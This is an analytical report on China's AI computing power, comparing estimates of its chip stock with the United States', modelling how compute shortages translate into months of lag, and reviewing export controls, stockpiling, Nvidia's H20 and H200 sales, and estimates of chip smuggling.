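Nobody has an exact count of China's AI chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates in 2026 that used opposite approaches. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips from every source, using company reports and sales data where they existed and simulations where they didn't. His estimate was 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. (The companion article quotes his figure as 2.7 million.) Chinese companies made about a third of that total. Chinese customers rent a little over a third abroad and bought or smuggled in the rest.

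In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated that China's AI services, from chatbots to surveillance, do enough work to keep 237,000 H100 equivalents busy around the clock. If chips in service are busy 55% of the time, China needs 431,000 of them.

To estimate the computing power needed for training, Corvino started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, added 50% for likely underreporting, and estimated how many runs all Chinese labs carry out in a year. This gave 298 million H100e-hours, or about 128,000 H100e if training clusters run four months a year at 80% utilization. Training and inference together need about 558,000 H100e. He then assumed that only 20% of China's whole stock is in use at any moment, which puts that stock at 2.8 million H100e.

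Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare numbers until both had finished, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the 20% is little more than a guess. Corvino's estimate would be 5.6 million with 10% and 1.9 million with 30%. The 20% is also oddly low for a country that is supposed to be short of chips. Either much of China's stock is hard to use, or Corvino missed much of the work the chips do, or China has fewer than 2.8 million. Zakaria's count is the better guide to the total.

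The best recent figures for the United States come from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records and data on Chinese production to estimate where chips ended up. In October 2026, Epoch put the US share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If the same shares applied then, the United States had about 14 million and China about 2 million.

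Other evidence points to about 2 million H100e inside China. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's count is 1.8 million. Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total implies about 2 million. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, which would be about 1.6 million H100e if the official meant 16-bit calculations.

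The ratio between the countries depends on what one counts. It falls to about five to one if the chips China rents abroad are included in its total, while Parrack puts it at nine to one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China had 15%. That is also five to one, but the dataset covered only large systems and doesn't show whether China has since fallen further behind.

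All these totals include chips that aren't running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* assumes a three-month delay between sale and operation, which cuts the world total at the end of 2025 from 20 million to 16 million.

### What a single lab can use

Each lab has only some of its country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Most of the other chips in the United States served cloud customers or ran things like advertising systems.

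China's smaller stock is also split among many companies. American chips are divided up too, so the contest is between individual labs. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, estimated in *Why America Wins* that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, compared with 5% to 10% for OpenAI. It used this comparison to explain why it expected China to be only three to six months behind with a fifth of the compute.

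If the Chinese government had pooled all 2.8 million H100 equivalents, the project would have had more compute than any American lab at the end of 2025. But it would have had to take chips from nearly every AI service in China, and many of the chips are in other countries.

A single training run needs chips that are close together, work well with one another and are free of other work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At 40% of peak speed, Horinger could complete the run of 10^26 operations described earlier in about five weeks, and Colossus 2 could complete a run fourteen times as large in the same time.

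Horinger would probably take longer than five weeks in practice. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) noted that large clusters of Huawei chips had historically run well below their peak speed. It concluded that China's own chips were too scattered among developers, and too often defective, to train a leading model.

A country with far fewer chips can still manage one good training run. Heim argued in his ChinaTalk essay that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than they affect any individual training run. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed. The shortage should be easier to see in how many such models China can train, how many experiments it can run beforehand and how many customers it can serve.

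### From a ratio to a number of months

A simple model turns a shortage of compute into a lag. Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor c each year, and better algorithms multiply what each operation achieves by a factor a each year. The follower has r times less compute, growing at the same rate, and uses methods that are d years old. After t years, the leader's effective compute has grown to (ca)^t, and the follower's is c^t × a^(t − d) / r. The lag L is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level:

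(ca)^(t − L) = c^t × a^(t − d) / r.

Dividing both sides by (ca)^t and taking logarithms gives

L = (ln r + d ln a) / ln(ca).

If training compute grows roughly fourfold a year (c = 4) and better methods make it roughly three times as effective each year (a = 3), a tenfold shortage of compute produces a lag of about 11 months, and a threefold shortage about 5. These figures assume that new methods reach the follower immediately. If they take half a year, the lag from a tenfold shortage rises to about 14 months.

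Published estimates of c vary because they measure the growth of different things. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch's November 2026 figures. OpenAI's own compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026).

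There is less evidence for *a*. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an older Epoch estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold increase per year. The table shows the lag in months.

| Assumptions | Threefold shortage | Sevenfold | Tenfold | Tenfold, methods six months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers (c = 4, a = 3) | 5 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| World computing capacity (c = 2.6, a = 2.8) | 7 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
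| OpenAI's compute (c = 4, a = 2.8) | 5 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Frontier training runs (c = 5, a = 2.8) | 5 | 9 | 10 | 13 |

These figures are illustrative, and a is the least certain input. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from five to 14 months. With c = 4, that range alone means a tenfold shortage could produce a lag of nine to 14 months.

The lag grows with the logarithm of the shortage. Each doubling of the shortage adds about three or four months, whether from twofold to fourfold or from tenfold to twentyfold. A ninefold shortage would produce twice the lag of a threefold one. Controls that greatly reduce China's compute may therefore lengthen the lag only modestly.

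If methods spread instantly, the average measured lag of seven months corresponds to a three- to fivefold shortage. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading labs falls in that range, while the national ratio of seven would mean a lag of nine to 12 months. The average lag is consistent with the lab ratio being the right one to use, but also with a larger effective shortage that Chinese labs partly make up for in other ways.

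### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for every lab, but labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. If a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese lab that had to discover everything itself would fall further behind every year. The time Chinese models take to match American ones has shown no clear trend since late 2024, so Chinese labs probably get many of their methods from elsewhere, for instance by reading published papers or studying other companies' models.

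Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to copy some of the abilities that the leader used compute to develop. This would make the lag shorter than the formula predicts, perhaps especially on tasks where good outputs are easy to collect.

Diminishing returns from larger training runs make the lag matter less, but they don't change its length in months as long as both sides get the same performance from the same compute. If another tenfold increase in compute brought only a small improvement, a model from a year ago would be nearly as good as the newest one.

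Finally, r is a single number, so it doesn't capture how a lab divides its chips. A Chinese company could put most of its compute into one flagship model and keep up on benchmarks, but it would have less left for customers and for the research behind the next model.

### Why a chip rule takes years to show

The chips a country already has keep working after a ban. Labs have used each generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on Nvidia's H800, which BIS had restricted 14 months earlier.

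A country cut off from new chips falls behind gradually, as its rival adds more. If two countries start with equal stocks and one never gets another chip, then at the current growth of 2.6-fold a year, its rival would have 2.6 times as much compute after one year and almost seven times as much after two. By the formula, the country without new chips would trail by about six months after the first year and a little under a year after the second. Even a complete cutoff would take that long to produce these lags, and the real controls have been far from complete.

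Developers also need time to turn new chips into a model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that weeks or months can pass between delivery and a working cluster. Developers must then run experiments, train the model and prepare it for release. A rule on chip sales therefore probably has most of its effect on released models one to three years later, so Chinese models released in 2026 would mainly reflect the rules of 2023 to 2025. A limit on rented chips could work faster, since a cloud company can end a contract but nobody can take back a chip already in China.

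The same delay applies when Washington relaxes the rules. In 2025 the Institute for Progress projected that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. It projected a ratio below four if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a scaled-down version of its Blackwell chips.

These ratios apply to one year's new chips, so the ratio of total stocks changes less. If the US starts with 14 million H100e and China with 2 million, and the US stock grows 2.6-fold in the year, the ratio of total stocks would rise from seven to about 13 under the full ban, or fall to about five if B30A sales brought the ratio of new chips to four to one. The formula gives a lag about six months longer under the ban than with those sales. Neither case happened, because Washington allowed sales of the H200 instead.

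### Where the unsold chips go

The calculation so far includes only what China loses. While chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to another buyer, usually an American one, which is why CNAS calls the allocation of chips "zero-sum". In late 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand was about three times what its advanced factories could make, and all three big makers of HBM had sold out their production for 2026. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build.

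In March 2026, with H200 sales to China held up, Nvidia moved production capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which American companies had already ordered.

An H200 and a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, can use the same kind of memory stack. The Institute for Progress estimates that if the supply of that memory limits production, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

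The argument that sales to China reduce US supply is much weaker for chips that Nvidia has already made. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling this stock to China at current prices would deprive American customers. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that their sales won't reduce US supply. They could plausibly do so for existing stock, but CNAS doubts that any company could credibly make that promise for new production.

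China's gain in chips would affect the lag more than American buyers' loss. IFP estimates that the rule could allow up to a million chips. If China added a million H200s to a stock of 2 million H100e, the US advantage would fall from about seven to one to just under five to one, which by the formula would shorten the lag by two to two and a half months. If all those chips were new and American buyers got 1.7 million H100e less as a result, the advantage would fall to about four to one, shortening the lag by less than another month.

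The argument is also weaker for 2024 and 2025. Electricity was then the most common limit on building AI data centers, according to CNAS, so a chip withheld from China helped American labs less. The shortage will eventually end, too. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to meet demand in 2027, though the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

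## Stockpiling and legal purchases

Chinese companies bought many of their Nvidia chips legally, either before a ban took effect or in versions that stayed under the export limits. AI chips last for years, so a company that expects a ban can stock up in advance. Stockpiling ties up money, and chips lose value as better ones come out, but a shortage can more than make up for that. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier, according to a source in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

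BIS often gives exporters some notice before a rule applies, and news of a planned rule can leak months earlier. Buyers can stockpile chips throughout that time. If the rule sets a threshold, they can also keep buying legally after it applies, because a manufacturer can redesign its chip to fall just below the threshold and sell it until BIS changes the threshold.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia limited data transfer between chips to 400 gigabytes a second on the A800 and H800 to get under the 2022 limit. These chips did AI calculations as fast as the A100 and H100, so buyers lost speed only when many chips had to work together.

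In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, equivalent to 32,000 H100s. The rest was for chips due in 2024.

BIS announced its second rule on October 17, 2023, to take effect on November 17. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the limits on its chips applied immediately. Buyers lost most of their month's notice, and Nvidia could no longer ship the orders due for delivery in 2024 without a license. However far ahead companies order, they can stockpile only chips that have already been made.

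### Memory and machines

Chinese companies had longer to prepare for the limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected a US rule. BIS announced the rule that December and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply with the HBM limits. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had collected 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) reports that every Huawei AI chip known to have been torn down by October 2025 contained TSMC processors and Korean memory from before the restrictions.

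Purchases of chipmaking equipment rose too. China accounted for 8% of ASML's system sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third, as new Dutch license requirements approached. ASML said it was filling orders from 2022 and earlier, so not all of the jump was a reaction to the deadline. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI. Much of this equipment makes older chips that the controls don't cover.

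### The H20

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 limits. The chip is weak at training but strong at inference, because its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,400 for the H100.

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the H20 in 2024, according to Brookings. At the commonly reported price of about $12,000 each, that would be 1 million to 1.25 million chips, though Brookings refers to hundreds of thousands. A million H20s have the processing speed of only 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of almost 1.2 million.

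On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. Five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Mobile World Live reported that the official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

By then Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in about the first ten weeks of the quarter and had orders for another $2.5 billion that it could not ship, according to NVIDIA (2025). Together, these sales and orders were about twice the quarterly average for 2024. Some buyers probably feared a ban, but Chinese companies also wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's new models, and the two motives can't be separated using the sales figures. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use.

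The Commerce Department reversed its restrictions on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were telling companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Brookings says Nvidia sold none after the reversal, but Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, a tiny amount compared with the year before.

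### The H200

On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to route them through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

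BIS made export licenses possible in January 2026. *From Chips to LLMs*, by Kumar and Sahu, reports that in the same month Beijing ordered agents to block H200 imports and officials told Chinese companies to buy the chip only when necessary. On April 22, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because the Chinese government wouldn't let companies buy them.

Brookings reports that this was still true in mid-May, although the United States had approved ten buyers by then. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

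Larger deliveries came later that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. The US licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 (Kumar and Sahu give 75,000), but Chinese regulators wanted buyers to keep most of them in Hong Kong, which can't supply enough electricity to run them. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

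On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centers that quarter. Before the controls, China had provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue.

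If an H200 cost about $27,000, a price reported when Washington was preparing the sales, $2.4 billion bought roughly 90,000 of them, and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. Hardly any had arrived there by mid-July, so Nvidia had probably not yet recorded most of them as sales. The 90,000 would add less than 5% to the roughly 2 million H100e inside China. Under the lag formula, that would shorten China's lag by about a week, while releasing all 600,000 would shorten it by about six weeks.

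Kress did not say why the shipments had stopped or whether they might resume. Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, and BIS had just released its rule on remote access. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security changing the company's market. Beijing's refusal alone could explain the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to add to the chips piled up in Hong Kong.

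Chinese companies have placed much larger orders for a chip that needs no license. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. If each card is as fast as an H20, the orders come to about 450,000 H100e. If each card is at the TPP limit of 4,800, they come to at most about 900,000 H100e.

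An order that size would raise the nominal computing power inside China by a quarter to a half. The cards would add less to training capacity, because Nvidia's workstation cards generally lack the fast links that large clusters need. Beijing could also block them, just as it stopped companies in 2025 from buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D.

### Whether to sell China weaker chips

In 2025 Washington also considered letting Nvidia sell the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, but President Trump decided against it. The table compares the B30A with the chips Nvidia did sell in China.

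| Chip | TPP relative to an H100 | Sales to China without a license | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 0.32 | November 2022 to October 2023 | BIS dropped the data-transfer threshold |
| H800 | 1.0 | 2023, until October | BIS dropped the data-transfer threshold |
| H20 | 0.15 | 2024 to April 2025 | US license requirement, then Chinese refusal |
| H200 | 1.0 | None | Small licensed sales in 2026, which Nvidia halted in November |
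| B30A | Almost 2 | None | Trump declined to allow sales |

Weakening each chip does little to hold back a buyer who can get as many as it wants. IFP expected the B30A to have half the performance of Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, the B300, at half the price. A lab could then build an equally powerful cluster by buying twice as many chips, which IFP estimated would cost only about 20% more than using B300s.

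IFP projects that a complete ban would give the United States 31 times as much new compute as China, assuming no chips are smuggled. If smugglers got 4% of US production into China, the ratio would be 11 or 12. That is a more realistic baseline for judging B30A sales, which would lower the ratio to just under four. The sales would still greatly reduce the US advantage, but by less than the 31-fold figure suggests. In IFP's most extreme scenario, where other US chip companies also sell freely to China, China would gain slightly more compute than the United States.

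The case against selling China the H200 is similar. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make on its own in a single year until 2028 or 2029. Split among four companies, the chips could fill four data centers, each almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. By the lag formula, they would cut China's lag behind the United States by about five months. China bought about 3% of that number in the quarter to October.

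Huang's main argument for selling was that it keeps China on American technology. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and each Nvidia sale takes a customer away from Huawei. In May 2025 he said that China already had AI and that the question was whether its market would "run on American platforms" (Inquirer, *Nvidia earnings beat expectations despite US export controls*). In April 2026 he called giving up that market a disservice to the United States.

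IFP replies that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so it can sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. Beijing can also create demand for Chinese chips by restricting foreign ones. This argument is strong while Huawei is short of chips but weakens as Chinese production grows.

Beijing's behavior has complicated both sides' arguments. IFP thought China's restrictions would probably be short-lived or narrow, and McGuire was almost certain that they were a negotiating tactic. Beijing was then offered a much better chip and still kept most of them out. But it did so largely to avoid the dependence on US chips that Huang had given as a reason for selling them. The analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings, said large H200 purchases could slow the adoption of Chinese chips and bring back dependence on a supplier that Washington had repeatedly shown it would restrict.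 The H20 ban of April 2025 had made that fear reasonable. Keeping China dependent on US chips requires Chinese officials to trust that the supply will last, and any use of that dependence as leverage destroys their trust.

Supporters of the sales also say that the revenue pays for American research. Nvidia expected the Chinese market for AI chips to grow to nearly $50 billion, according to Fortune (2025), but it is not short of money for research. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses. The argument would be stronger for a smaller chipmaker, or if Nvidia had trouble selling its chips elsewhere.

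### How long a stockpile lasts

A stockpile quickly loses its value for frontier training. The computing power used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. At that rate, a company with exactly enough chips for one frontier run could do about a quarter of a run in the same time a year later, and less than 6% after two years. Ten times as many chips would be enough for about 19 months, and each doubling of a stockpile adds less than six months.

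Older chips remain useful for experiments, smaller models and inference, and a lab can combine them with newer ones. Kumar and Sahu say that DeepSeek probably trained its V4 model on a mix of H800s and Huawei chips. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, two and a half years after BIS restricted the H800.

Chips used for inference become outdated more slowly than chips used for training. The H20 calculates at about a fifteenth of the speed of a Blackwell B200, but it reads its memory half as fast, and memory speed often limits inference. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, but China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can keep them running longer.

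The H200s in Hong Kong become less valuable the longer they wait. By November 2026, Nvidia was already shipping Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a chip first used after a year's delay will provide only about 40% as large a share of that capacity as it would have a year earlier.

Huawei's stockpiled HBM stays usable in storage, but when it runs out, the company will depend on Chinese HBM and whatever it can smuggle in. In October 2025, IFP expected China's 2026 HBM production to be enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, about a sixth of the number the stockpile could supply.

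Chipmaking machines last much longer than chips and can run for decades with parts and maintenance. A lithography machine that reached China in 2023 could still be making chips in the 2030s. The rush to buy equipment may therefore add more to China's computing power than the rush to buy chips.

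## Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers can also get restricted chips from smugglers, who had probably brought several hundred thousand H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025. The most detailed estimate has a median of 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power at the time, but the true number could easily be half or twice that.

Smuggling grew as the US rules tightened. An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found that smuggling was limited but might increase. Demand for smuggled chips rose when BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in 2023, and again when it restricted the H20 in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July 2025.

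### How the chips get there

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes much the same pattern across the known cases. A front company buys the chips legally from a US supplier. Its paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends the chips on to China. The first sale looks lawful, so controls that focus on it miss what happens later.

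CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two kinds of buyer: small shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that buy in bulk from server makers and pass on part of what they buy. Cloud companies probably account for more of the smuggled chips, since a data center has an obvious reason to order thousands. Chinese-owned companies in the United States have also leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS investigation reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

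Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them openly. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to have them. Researchers can use this open market to estimate the volume of smuggled chips from the Chinese side.

### Estimates from court cases and dealers

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would be about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. CNAS repeatedly simulated smuggling through shell companies and cloud companies, drawing unknowns such as the number of cloud companies acting as fronts and the size of their orders at random from plausible ranges.

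As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied around 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same chips.

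Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) made two estimates, one from chips leaving the legal supply chain and one from chips on sale in China. On the supply side, it added up the allegations in indictments and news reports and got about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100e.
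- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's own count at the company's sites came to only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are worth about 111,000 H100e.

About 40% of the evidence consists of Megaspeed's missing chips, which might not be in China. Prosecutors say most of the Supermicro servers went to China, but they explicitly place only $510 million worth there. To allow for these doubts, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, lets the Megaspeed figure go as low as zero, and takes about a fifth off everything for inaccurate reporting. It then divides the result by its estimate of the share of smuggling that comes to light, which has a median of 25%.

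A simplified calculation shows that the detection rate matters most among these assumptions. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases come to about 190,000 H100e, or 150,000 after the deduction for inaccurate reporting. If 25% of all smuggling is detected, the total is about 600,000, close to the median of 530,000 in Epoch's full simulation. The total falls to 190,000 if 80% is detected and rises to 1.5 million if 10% is. Epoch's 90% interval for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone could account for nearly all of the uncertainty. The 25% figure is drawn by analogy, partly from how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

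For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled up the result, because it guessed that about 18% of smuggled chips reach their users without passing through a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

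Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the court cases and other evidence of diversion, and got 660,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is narrower than either original interval because averaging lets their errors cancel out. This assumes the errors are independent, but both estimates use some of the same news stories, and the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may include some of the Supermicro servers, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Epoch also says it is almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, which is a stronger claim than its own simulations support.

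| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The medians for single years don't add up exactly to the median for both years.) Epoch AI's figures are higher mainly because it assumes newer chips, with Blackwells making up about half of those smuggled in 2025, while ChinaTalk assumed mostly H100s. The rough agreement between the three estimates is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS.

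By Epoch's figures, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would therefore be about 20% of the chips inside China at the bottom of the interval for smuggling, 35% at the median and 57% at the top. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), Grunewald, who helped build the CNAS model, also counts the chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. He concludes that smuggled and remotely used chips together are probably almost half of China's AI compute.

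### What trade statistics can show

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. Two countries normally record the same shipment, one as an export and the other as an import. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). A gap like this would appear if exporters in Malaysia mislabeled AI servers and importers in China, who have less to hide, declared them correctly.

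In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport that had been declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October, of servers declared as electric components. Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips.

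At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. The two figures can't be added because some of the Malaysian servers may belong to cases Epoch had already counted.

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes larger claims in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). It says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and that public trade statistics alone point to at least $11 billion worth in 2026. Assuming an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and a B200 about 2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 1.7 million if all were B200s.

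SemiAnalysis sells data on chip shipments, so it benefits if people think official numbers leave out a lot. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also relies partly on private sources that outsiders can't check. The trade figures are public, so others can test whether they have a more innocent explanation.

Nanos and colleagues point out that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, but this gap is weak evidence of smuggling. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan that travels through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's data and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with legal servers too, so the gap mostly shows that servers reach China through other countries.

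The same recording practice could distort Juniewicz's comparison. If China's $3.8 billion covers only servers made in Malaysia, some of them may have gone legally to Singapore or Hong Kong first, and Malaysia would have recorded them as exports to those places. The figure would also leave out any Taiwanese-made servers that smugglers sent through Malaysia. The true flow could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap.

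The customs categories are also very broad. TrendForce (2025) notes that the heading for Nvidia's AI servers also covers budget notebooks. It also includes ordinary servers for websites and office software, which exporters can sell to China freely. Nanos and colleagues have a better argument based on price. The Indonesian and Malaysian trade averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026.

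A high average price doesn't prove that most of the units were AI servers. One $3.5 million rack of AI chips and nine ordinary servers at $50,000 each would average $395,000. But the rack would make up nearly 90% of the value, and the $11 billion figure measures value. Licensed H200s could explain part of the $11 billion, though Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of them in China in the quarter to October and had to route them through the United States.

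If all $11 billion were spent on eight-chip B200 servers at $400,000 each, and every server reached China, the total would be about 220,000 chips, or 500,000 H100e. That is close to Epoch's estimate for all of 2025. Adding it to Epoch's total through 2025 gives about 1.2 million H100e, at the lower end of what 1.5 gigawatts could power. The SemiAnalysis figures are therefore plausible if smuggling continued in 2026 at roughly its 2025 pace. SemiAnalysis believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of these chips, but it provides the details only to subscribers.

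C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only shipments that documents identify as restricted chips. It found 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian statistics. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, since smugglers rarely name restricted chips on customs forms.

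### The prosecutions

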